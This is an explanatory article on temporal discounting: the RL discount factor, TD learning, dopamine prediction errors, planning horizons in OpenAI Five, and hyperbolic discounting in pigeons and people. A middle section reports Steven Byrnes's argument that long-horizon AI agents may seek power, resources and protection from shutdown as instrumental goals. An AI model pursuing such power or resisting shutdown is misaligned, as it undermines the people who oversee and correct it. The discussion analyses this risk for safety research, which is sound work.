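# How far ahead brains and reinforcement-learning agents look: temporal discounting, multiple timescales and power-seeking

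## What discounting is and why an agent's horizon matters

Temporal discounting means valuing a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. Economists and psychologists use the idea to describe how people and animals choose between rewards with different delays. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. How steeply an agent discounts affects how far ahead it looks when making decisions, so discounting also comes up in arguments about whether future AI systems would make long-range plans that nobody asked for.

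The basic case is a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. A pigeon in a laboratory box can peck one key for a little grain now, or another for more grain after a wait. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stranger who offers someone a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, faced such choices throughout a match. Players gather gold from small computer-controlled units, but a team wins only by destroying the main building in the other team's base (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A character can stay and collect gold now, or leave to join an attack that may help win the match much later.

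Any agent that chooses between reward now and reward later has to weigh one against the other. In a reinforcement-learning program, engineers choose a number that sets this weighting. For pigeons and people, researchers have to infer the weighting from their choices and, more recently, from recordings of their neurons.

### Reward, value and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever chooses the actions. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number (say, 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

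Reward is immediate. Value is a prediction: the total reward that an agent can expect from its present state onward if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols,

V = E[Σ γ^t r_t] = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's contribution by γ.

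*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for using a discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction could go on for ever, and it encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The overview also interprets γ as a belief about survival, with 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if that chance were one per cent.

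Raw discount factors are hard to interpret because values that look nearly the same, such as 0.99 and 0.999, can give very different horizons. The usual remedy is to use the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … and roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives a formula for the number of steps it takes a reward to lose half its value, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

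Brains have no obvious "steps", so their discounting is easier to describe with a time constant, τ, which is the delay after which an exponentially discounted reward keeps about 37% of its value. At γ = 0.99 the time constant is 99.5 steps and the effective horizon is 100, and the two are nearly equal whenever γ is close to 1. To work out from γ how far ahead an agent looks in real time, one also has to know how long a step lasts. In the overview's example, an agent with a γ of 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second has a horizon of two seconds.

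Rewards beyond an agent's horizon still carry some weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction, the tolerance, of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1%, that is 459 steps, rather than the 100 given by 1/(1 − γ). A reward 300 steps away still counts for about 5% of its face value, so the agent will prefer it to an immediate reward if it is more than about twenty times as large.

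*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two toy problems to show how the discount factor γ changes a decision. In both, an agent stands at a fork. In the first, the right-hand branch gives a larger but later reward, so the agent goes left if γ is below 0.5 and right if it is above. In the second, the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². That is 12.5 when γ is 0.5, but only 4.5 when γ is 0.1 or 0.9. If the left-hand branch has a modest value, the agent turns right only when γ is in the middle of its range. A very low γ heavily discounts the 50, while a very high γ leaves the later loss large enough to cancel most of the gain. A longer horizon therefore gives more weight to later losses as well as later gains.

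The other way to limit the sum is to stop it at the end of an episode. An episode is the bounded stretch of experience over which reward is summed in training, such as one match of Dota 2 or one conversation with a chatbot. When it ends, the environment resets and a new episode begins. If engineers know the length of an episode in advance, they can set γ to 1, since a sum with finitely many terms can't grow without limit. *TD or not TD* (2018) treats discounting and cutting the sum off after a fixed number of steps as the two standard options. With a γ of 0.99, the reward at step 101 counts 99% as much as the reward at step 100, whereas with a cut-off at step 100 it doesn't count at all.

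### How an agent learns values

An agent doesn't start out knowing the value of anything. It could wait until an episode is over, add up what it got and correct its predictions then. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker off the mark. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the 1980s, and Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe it as an extension to real time of an older model of how animals learn from surprise. The agent compares each prediction with the one it makes a moment later, and corrects the earlier one:

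V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η[r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

The term in brackets is the TD error. It is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the agent had predicted for the previous state. The learning rate, η, sets how much of the error goes into the correction. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that, intuitively, when value rises suddenly but predictably, the states before the rise were undervalued.

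An example simplified from one in the overview shows the mechanism. A corridor has three positions, A, B and C, and a goal just past C that gives a reward of 1. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and η is 1, so each correction removes the whole error. The agent repeatedly walks the corridor from A to the goal.

- On the first walk nothing surprising happens until the last step. There the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and C's value becomes 1.
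- On the second walk, the step from B to C pays nothing but arrives somewhere worth 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so B's value becomes 0.9.
- On the third walk A's value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. From then on every error is zero and learning stops.

The prediction has moved back one position per walk, without the agent having to remember a whole walk. Each time value passes back a position, the discount factor reduces it by a tenth.

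With γ = 0.5, the values become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the agent still walks to the goal because no other reward is available. If we add an exit beside A that pays 0.5 immediately, the agent with γ = 0.9 still walks to the goal, which is worth 0.81 to it from A. The agent with γ = 0.5 takes the exit, because the goal is worth only 0.25 to it. An agent that discounts steeply can therefore still work for a distant reward when there is no nearer one to take instead, which is easy to forget when people say that a low-γ agent "ignores" the future.

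Many systems have a critic, which learns the values, and an actor, which holds the policy and picks the actions. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes how one prediction error can train both. The error corrects the critic's estimate and makes the action just taken more or less likely next time.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Brains seem to do something similar. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons in macaques with the TD error and found a close match. By Dudhabhate and Costa's account, between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared, didn't react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. As in the corridor example, the surprise moves back from the reward to the earliest thing that predicts it. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner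 and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, report that the responses also shrink as the delay to the reward grows, as one would expect if the signal carries a discounted value. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several rewards in sequence, in which the neurons tracked the error in predicting the discounted sum of all the rewards. There is also causal evidence from Steinberg and colleagues, who stimulated dopamine neurons in rats with light and got the animals to learn about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored as redundant. However, many dopamine neurons don't behave this way, and some experiments find that dopamine drives learning even without a reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD account a good deal or to abandon it. Questions about discounting require only the weaker claim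 that many dopamine neurons carry something like a TD error and that delay makes it smaller.

### Brain-like AGI and power-seeking

If brains learn by something like reinforcement learning, an AI built on the same plan might inherit the brain's way of weighing the future. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, supposes that someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do every intelligent thing that people can do. He calls it brain-like AGI if it learns and thinks on principles similar to the human brain's. Brain-like AGI doesn't exist, and Byrnes distinguishes it sharply from today's language models, which he thinks get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation.

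Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain's volume, produces nothing useful at first and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is innate. One of its jobs is to supply the reward, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes argues that friendship and fairness also have their roots there. A brain-like AGI would have a corresponding slot in its source code for a reward function, where its programmers could put whatever they liked. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what to put there to make the result safe. In an earlier post, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he compares the safety-relevant parts of such a system to actor-critic reinforcement learning with a world model that the agent uses to plan.

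Not all neuroscientists accept this picture. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution built specialised modules into it. But the question about horizons relies only on the claim that reward comes from a fairly simple innate system, while most of a person's specific desires are learned. For example, the brainstem has no innate representation of debt, yet a person can learn to want to get out of debt and organise their life around that goal for years.

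The worry about such systems is power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because they help with many different goals. An agent can seek these things without valuing them for their own sake, a tendency AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes traces it to preferences about the state of the world in the future, and above all the distant future, "weeks or months or longer", because investments in future options take time to become useful. An agent that wanted only to finish its current sentence well would have little reason to acquire more computing power.

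He allows that a capable AI might not be a pure power-seeker, since people mix preferences about future outcomes with other kinds. But he argues that developers couldn't simply leave out preferences about the future, because an AI without them would get nothing important done, and a less careful competitor would overtake its makers.

If power-seeking needs a long horizon, and the discount factor γ sets the horizon, then a low γ should make an agent safer by limiting its power-seeking. The second premise is the weak one, because "horizon" can mean several things.

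### What "horizon" can mean

An agent's horizon can mean the one set by the discount in its learning rule, the γ that shrinks value as it passes back from state to state, or it can mean the length of the episode. Engineers can look up both numbers, which differ even in ordinary systems. At one stage of its training, OpenAI Five had a γ of 0.9993, which Berner and colleagues convert to a horizon of 180 seconds, while a match lasted about 45 minutes and some 20,000 steps.

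An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future outcomes can lie and still change what it does, whatever discount factor it was trained with. No configuration file specifies this horizon, so researchers have to measure it by varying an outcome at a given distance, holding everything nearer fixed, and seeing whether the agent chooses differently. A person who spends years getting out of debt has a goal horizon of years, but it isn't obvious that any learning rule in that person's brain has a time constant to match. Similarly, reward that would arrive after an episode ends never reinforces anything, but that alone doesn't show that a goal learned inside episodes must concern only what happens inside them.

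Researchers also disagree about the form discounting takes, and there are four main accounts. On the exponential account, value falls by the same fraction in every unit of delay, as γ^t does, so preferences never change merely because time passes. On the hyperbolic account, value falls as 1/(1 + kt), fast at first and then slowly. This would explain why many people take a million today over 1.1 million tomorrow but, as Fedus and colleagues note, choose the larger sum when the dates are 365 and 366 days away. On a third account, the brain learns many exponentially discounted values in parallel, each with its own time constant, and a blend of them can look hyperbolic. The average-reward account drops the discount factor. The agent instead maximises reward per unit of time, so it weighs any delay against the reward it could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

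## The single exponential discount factor of conventional agents

Most reinforcement-learning agents discount future rewards exponentially, with one fixed discount factor γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes an alternative, still treated this as the norm in 2026. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937, long before reinforcement learning became a field, and it became standard in both economics and computer science despite considerable criticism (Lattimore and Hutter, *Time Consistent Discounting*, 2011).

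The best argument for a single exponential discount factor is that an agent with a constant discount rate never has a reason to drop a plan just because time has passed. The agent can also learn values one step at a time, and these values are proven to converge.

### Why a constant rate keeps plans consistent

Suppose that at time 0 an agent compares two plans that differ only from time k onward. Plan A pays a_t at each time t and plan B pays b_t. The agent prefers A if the first sum below is positive. When time k arrives every delay is shorter by k, so the agent now looks at the second sum:

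At time 0: Σ_{t≥k} γ^t (a_t − b_t)

At time k: Σ_{t≥k} γ^(t−k) (a_t − b_t) = γ^(−k) × Σ_{t≥k} γ^t (a_t − b_t)

The second sum is the first multiplied by a positive number, so it has the same sign and the agent still prefers A. Waiting alone doesn't change this preference, though new information could.

An exponential discounter makes the same choice between a million on one day and 1.1 million the next, whether the first day is today or a year from now. It waits for the larger sum only if its daily γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. People who would take the million today but wait the extra day a year from now aren't discounting exponentially.

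Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind under which an agent never reverses its preference between two rewards as time passes. If w(n) is the weight of a reward n steps away, the ratio w(n+1)/w(n) determines how the agent trades that reward against one a step later. After one step, the same two rewards are n − 1 and n steps away, so the ratio becomes w(n)/w(n−1). For the agent never to reverse its preference, whatever the sizes of the rewards, the two ratios must be equal for every n. If the common ratio is γ, then w(n) = γ^n w(0).

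Other schemes become possible if the weights can also depend on the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a scheme is time-consistent exactly when, at every age, the agent's weights for the remaining time steps are proportional to the weights it gave those steps at the start. An engineer can therefore assign any weights to time steps, and the agent will be consistent if it sticks to them. One example is a fixed lifetime, in which every reward before step m counts in full and no reward after it counts.

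A planning window that moves along with the agent makes its plans inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent can cash out or move on at each step, and cashing out yields a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent counts only rewards in the present step and the next one. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next, so it moves on, intending to cash out at the second step. There it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 next, and moves on again. It keeps postponing in this way and never collects a reward. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values cashing out after zero, one, two and three moves at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it moves on twice, takes the 3/4 and never revises the plan.

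This is a worst case. Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a moving window of this kind. These programs rarely get into serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent with a nearly consistent discounting scheme loses little reward, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

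Consistency doesn't determine which γ to use, though. An agent with γ = 0 is consistent but can't learn to do anything whose reward comes more than one step later.

### Why the values converge

The TD update works because the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the value of the next state. Since γ^(n+1) = γ × γ^n, the agent can compute the next state's value as if it were already there and then multiply it by γ. Hyperbolic weights lack this property. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) notes that Bellman's principle of optimality fails with such weights. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the agent reaches it, and the usual methods for computing values depend on that.

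A γ below 1 also keeps values finite. If no reward exceeds R, no value can exceed R/(1 − γ). The sum of hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt), grows slowly but without limit. In a task that never ends, an agent using these weights might be unable to rank two plans because both have infinite value.

The proof of convergence uses the Bellman update, which replaces the estimated value of every state with

(TV)(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

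where s′ is the state that follows and the maximum is over the available actions. Take any two sets of estimates, V and U, that differ by at most D in any state. For a given action the reward is the same under both, and the averages over next states differ by at most D, so the brackets differ by at most γD. The maxima then differ by at most γD too. Mathematicians call an update that shrinks gaps like this a contraction.

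Now let U be the true values, which the update does not change. Whatever the initial guess, each round of updates reduces the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size. The error falls below 1% of its starting size after at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

With γ = 1, a unique solution is no longer guaranteed. For example, if two states always lead to each other and give no reward, the equation holds whenever both have the same value, whether that is 0, 7 or a million. With γ = 0.9, going round the loop gives V = 0.81V, so V has to be 0.

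The proof assumes an exact update in every state, but a neural network only approximates one. Fedus and colleagues note that the size of γ still affects how stable learning is in practice. This is one reason engineers tune it like any other setting.

### Why a shorter horizon can work better

So far γ has been part of the task, specifying how much later rewards matter. But engineers can also train an agent with a different γ from the one they use to judge it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the two in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor, γ_e, defines good performance, while the algorithm uses the planning discount factor, γ, to find a policy.

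If an agent had a perfect model of its world, the only reason to plan with a lower γ would be to save computing time. But agents usually have to estimate the model from limited data, and then a long horizon makes overfitting more likely. With γ = 0, the only optimal policy, barring ties, is to take the best immediate reward in each state. As γ rises, what happens next matters more, so more policies could be optimal, depending on the model. A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and Jiang and colleagues prove that at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The more such policies there are, the more likely the agent is to choose a bad one because of noise in the data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated the number of potentially optimal policies by sampling and found that it grows gradually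 with γ, so engineers can use γ to control overfitting quite finely.

The trade-off appears in a bound on how much value the agent loses by planning with γ and an estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_e − γ) / [(1 − γ_e)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[(1/2n) log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which is zero when γ = γ_e. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rises with n.

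To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions each, and set γ_e to 0.99. For each world they made 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions. They built a model from each data set, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and scored each policy in the true world with γ_e. The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Those values correspond to effective horizons of roughly two to three steps, compared with 100 steps for γ_e.

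These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. When several values of γ did equally well, the researchers chose one at random, which lowers the average. The worlds also favour short horizons, since each action leads to a random mix of five states and its effects soon fade. The losses are better evidence. Planning at γ = 0.99 lost a relatively large amount of value with few data, γ = 0.3 did badly with plenty of data, and no fixed γ was best throughout.

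A similar effect appears when the model is accurate but the agent can only sample from it. On a planning benchmark called RockSample, the same team let a search algorithm simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. The algorithm always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found the equivalent for TD learning, where the agent has no model. The TD error under a lower γ can be rewritten as

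r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_e) × [(γ_e/γ)r + γ_e V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e − γ)/γ)V(s)]

Apart from the last term, the bracket is an ordinary TD error with the higher discount factor and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls every value estimate towards zero, large ones more strongly. With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this term is a tenth of V(s). So lowering γ is mathematically the same as keeping γ_e and adding a penalty on large value estimates, which is a form of regularisation, a standard way to stop a learner from fitting noise. The penalty applies only to states that the agent visits, and in Amit and colleagues' experiments a lower γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

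They also trained simulated robots on limited data and scored them on total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 was best. Lower values generally did better with less data, and for a robot called Ant with 100,000 steps the best γ was 0.8, an effective horizon of five steps. Results varied widely between robots. In small grid worlds, penalizing large learned parameters helped about as much as lowering γ, which suggests that the benefit there came from steadier estimates rather than from discounting the future more heavily.

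A low γ can also hurt an agent's performance. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information. On two tasks that require several observations before a decision, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, because the discount shrank the benefit of further observations too much. At γ = 0.99, the success rate of the agent that valued information was 22 percentage points higher on one task and 7 points higher on the other. On a third task, with only one way to gather information, γ hardly mattered.

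The best setting therefore depends on the task as well as the data. In the grid worlds of *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, agents that collected scattered rewards did best with effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps, and agents that had to catch a disappearing jackpot did best with 128. The experiments were small, with five runs per setting.

The discount factor γ in a training configuration can be a poor guide to what the engineers want from the agent. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) describes a common arrangement in which engineers train an agent with a discount but judge it on its total reward over a fixed period. They may have chosen a low γ only because data were scarce.

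### From steps to seconds

Because γ applies at each step, the horizon in seconds is the effective horizon divided by the number of decisions per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so it made 7.5 decisions per second. Its γ was 0.9993 at one stage of training, but *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. The table compares these values with the usual setting for simulated robots, those of the grid-world agents, and the 0.99 shared by three imaginary agents.

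| Agent | γ | Decisions per second | Effective horizon in steps | Horizon in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, one stage of training | 0.9993 | 7.5 | about 1,430 | about 3 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, as given by Raiman and colleagues | 0.99984 | 7.5 | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Simulated robots, common setting | 0.99 | depends on the simulator | 100 | depends on the simulator |
| Grid-world agents collecting scattered rewards | 0.938 to 0.969 | no clock | 16 to 32 | none |
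| Imaginary agent, one decision a second | 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Imaginary agent, one decision a minute | 0.99 | 1/60 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Imaginary agent, one decision a day | 0.99 | 1/86,400 | 100 | 100 days |

If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame with the same γ of 0.99984, its horizon would have dropped from 14 minutes to three and a half. To keep the horizon fixed when steps become four times shorter, engineers have to replace γ with its fourth root. The horizon of an AI agent that writes text also depends on what counts as a step. A γ of 0.99 covers about a paragraph if each step is one token (a word or part of a word), but about four days if each step is a whole action, such as running an hour-long experiment.

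The small difference between OpenAI Five's two discount factors has a large effect. At the start of a 20,000-step match, the reward for winning is discounted to less than a millionth of its full value with γ = 0.9993, but to about 4% with γ = 0.99984. Berner and colleagues also rewarded the agent for more immediate achievements, such as gathering resources, and report that these extra rewards were important for successful training.

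To estimate how far ahead the finished agent planned, Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict events, such as the destruction of a tower, from its internal state. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out, well short of 14 minutes. But the small networks had their own decay factor, with a horizon of about two minutes, so they were poorly suited to finding longer plans. The result is therefore only a lower bound on how far ahead the agent looked.

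### Cutting off the episode instead

An agent can also use no discount, setting γ to 1 and letting the end of the episode limit the sum of rewards. This suits tasks with a single reward at the end. Suppose a language model writes a 1,000-token answer and then receives one reward for all of it. If each token is a step and γ is 0.99, the first token gets only about 0.004% of the reward, so the model gets almost no signal about how to begin. Setting γ to 1 gives every token full credit.

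A discount shrinks a reward according to its delay, whereas a cut-off ignores any reward that arrives after a fixed date. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or start a job that pays 10 after 60 steps. With γ = 0.95 and no cut-off, the job is worth 10 × 0.95^60, or about 0.46, so the agent always turns it down. With γ = 1 and an episode of 100 steps, it accepts the job at any point up to step 40 and refuses it from then on. The refusals are consistent with its plan, though they may look like growing impatience, because at step 1 the agent would already have agreed to refuse the job at step 50. Lattimore and Hutter show that a fixed lifetime like this is time-consistent, but someone has to know the lifetime in advance. Tasks that never end have no such date, and some researchers argue that discounting is the wrong objective for those tasks too.

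In the TD update, the agent corrects its value estimate towards r + γV(s′) at an ordinary step, but towards r alone at the last step of an episode, because the episode has no next step. Events after the episode therefore can't affect any value the agent learns.

Training data can be cut before an episode ends. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, which were sent for training before the match had finished. Within a slice, the algorithm traced errors back through the network for only 16 steps, about two seconds. The agent still learned to win 45-minute matches, because the critic's prediction at the end of a slice can stand in for the rewards from the rest of the match. If the engineers had treated the end of each slice as the end of the match and set the next value to zero, they would have trained the agent to ignore everything more than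 34 seconds away.

If an episode has a constant chance of ending at each step, that chance acts as an exponential discount, with γ as the probability of surviving each step. Fedus and colleagues call a known, constant risk a strong assumption, since an agent in a richer world may not know how large the risk is. If the agent is unsure of the risk, discounting by the chance of survival gives a non-exponential curve, which is exactly hyperbolic for one simple distribution of beliefs about the risk.

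## Hyperbolic discounting as a description of animal and human choice

An exponential discounter never changes its mind just because a reward has come closer. Pigeons, rats and people often do. Psychologists therefore usually describe their choices with a hyperbola:

V = A/(1 + kD)

In the hyperbolic equation V = A/(1 + kD), V is the present value of a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D, and k sets how steeply value falls. A reward loses half its value over a delay of 1/k. *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice* (Takahashi, 2011) gives the discount rate at delay D as k/(1 + kD), which shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.1 per day, the rate is 10% a day for a reward that is about to arrive, 5% for one 10 days away and 2.5% for one 30 days away.

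### Measuring the curve

An animal has to learn from experience what each option gives. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a typical design in which one lever gives a rat one food pellet immediately and another gives two pellets after three seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, so the rat learns what each one gives. On the trials in between, it can choose between them.

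James Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure, which he described in 1987, finds the delay at which an animal has no preference between two rewards. A pigeon might choose between a red key, which gives 2 seconds of access to grain after 10 seconds, and a green key, which gives 6 seconds of access after a longer delay. The green key's delay goes up or down many times per session, depending on the bird's choices, until it reaches the indifference point, where the bird picks the two keys about equally often.

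Mazur's method can distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential without a prior estimate of k. Suppose a small reward A₁ after delay D₁ is worth exactly as much as a large reward A₂ after delay D₂. Solving for D₂ gives

Hyperbolic: D₂ = (A₂/A₁) × D₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k

Exponential: D₂ = D₁ + ln(A₂/A₁)/k

If discounting is exponential, each second added to the small reward's delay adds one second to the delay at which the large reward is equally attractive. If it is hyperbolic and the large reward is three times the size, each second adds three. In *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, Mazur and Biondi (2009) offered both species one portion of food against two, one against three, and two against three. The number of seconds added depended on the ratio of the amounts, which rules out an exponential with a fixed rate. This holds even if three portions aren't worth exactly three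 times as much as one, because under such an exponential the increase is one second for any pair of values. In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur adjusted the amount of food instead of the delay and found similar effects of delay in pigeons.

Researchers can measure discounting in people by asking them questions. *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards* gives a typical example, a choice between $50 today and $100 in seven days. In a titrated version, each answer determines the next offer. If someone takes the $50, the next immediate offer is lower, and if they choose to wait, it is higher. The offers converge on the immediate amount that the person values as much as the delayed $100. Repeating this at several delays produces a curve of how the value of the $100 changes with delay.

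In an early study by the economist Richard Thaler, people said that $15 now was worth the same to them as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, whereas an exponential discounter's rate would be constant. The simple hyperbola doesn't fit them exactly either, since k would have to fall from 0.33 per month at three months to 0.16 at three years. Many researchers therefore raise the denominator to a power, V = A/(1 + kD)^s, and call the result a hyperboloid. Some improvement over the simple hyperbola is to be expected, because the extra parameter makes the curve more flexible. In *Delay discounting of monetary rewards over a wide range of amounts*, Green, Myerson and colleagues asked people about hypothetical sums from $20 to $10 million and found that the hyperboloid fitted better than two models popular in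 neuroeconomics.

### How preferences reverse

Suppose someone with k = 0.1 per day can have $50 now or $100 in 15 days. The $100 is worth 100/(1 + 1.5) = 40, so they take the $50. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the $50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the $100 is worth 100/5.5 = 18.2, so they choose the $100. The table shows the same pair of rewards as they get closer, and compares the hyperbola with an exponential curve that also halves a reward's value at a delay of 10 days.

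| Days until the $50 | Hyperbolic value of $50 | Hyperbolic value of $100 | Exponential value of $50 | Exponential value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 35.4 |

The hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the $100 but switches to the $50 five days before it is due, while the exponential chooser wants the $50 all along. Under hyperbolic discounting, anyone who prefers a smaller, immediate reward to a larger, later one must prefer the larger one when both are far enough away.

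Pigeons switch from a smaller, sooner reward to a larger, later one when both are delayed by the same extra amount. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) trained six birds for 320 sessions over 11 months. One key gave 2 seconds of food after a delay of D seconds, and the other gave 4 seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the quick reward didn't bring the next trial forward. With D at 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. As D rose towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger one, each before D reached 8 seconds. When D went back to 0.01 seconds, four birds returned to the smaller reward and two stayed with the larger.

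The numbers fit the simple hyperbola only loosely. If 4 seconds of food is worth twice as much as 2, the formula predicts a switch at D = 4 − 1/k, which is under 4 seconds for any k. Explaining a switch beyond 4 seconds would require a different value for food or a different curve. The two birds that didn't switch back are harder to explain with any fixed curve. They may have formed a habit or learned that waiting brings more food.

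An animal that foresees its preference reversing could gain by preventing the reversal. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second delay, and the birds always took the smaller reward. The researchers then added an earlier choice between two keys. After T seconds, one key led to the same pair of options and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When T was short, the pigeons chose the key that led to both options and then took the smaller reward, but when T was long, they chose the key that led only to the larger one.

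In 1974 George Ainslie tested whether pigeons would peck a key whose only effect was to remove a later temptation. Three of his ten birds learned to do so consistently and left the key alone when it had no such effect, so some pigeons can learn to commit themselves. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) note in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that people have done something similar, putting their Christmas money in savings accounts they couldn't easily draw on because they expected to spend it by summer otherwise.

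### Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic form

Economists often use a simpler curve, which David Laibson applied to saving in 1997. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward D periods away has a weight of βδ^D, with β and δ between 0 and 1. β reduces the weight of every delayed reward by the same factor, and δ discounts it exponentially with delay.

If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 per day, the $100 in 15 days is worth 100 × 0.5 × 0.86 = $43, so the person takes $50 now. When both rewards are 30 days further off, β applies to both and doesn't affect the choice. The $50 is then worth $18.50 and the $100 is worth $31.80, so the person chooses the $100. This form appeals to economists because it keeps most of the convenient mathematics of exponential discounting and still produces reversals.

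Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic form, however, allows reversals only when the smaller reward becomes immediate. In a study by Ainslie and Haendel, a substantial number of people preferred $50 now to $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Those who still preferred the $50 at three months no longer did when the dates were 12 and 18 months away. Neither reward was immediate in either of these delayed choices, so β can't explain the second change. Green and colleagues' money data also fitted the hyperboloid better than the quasi-hyperbolic curve. Laibson's form is a useful approximation for models of saving, but it doesn't describe the detailed shape of discounting well.

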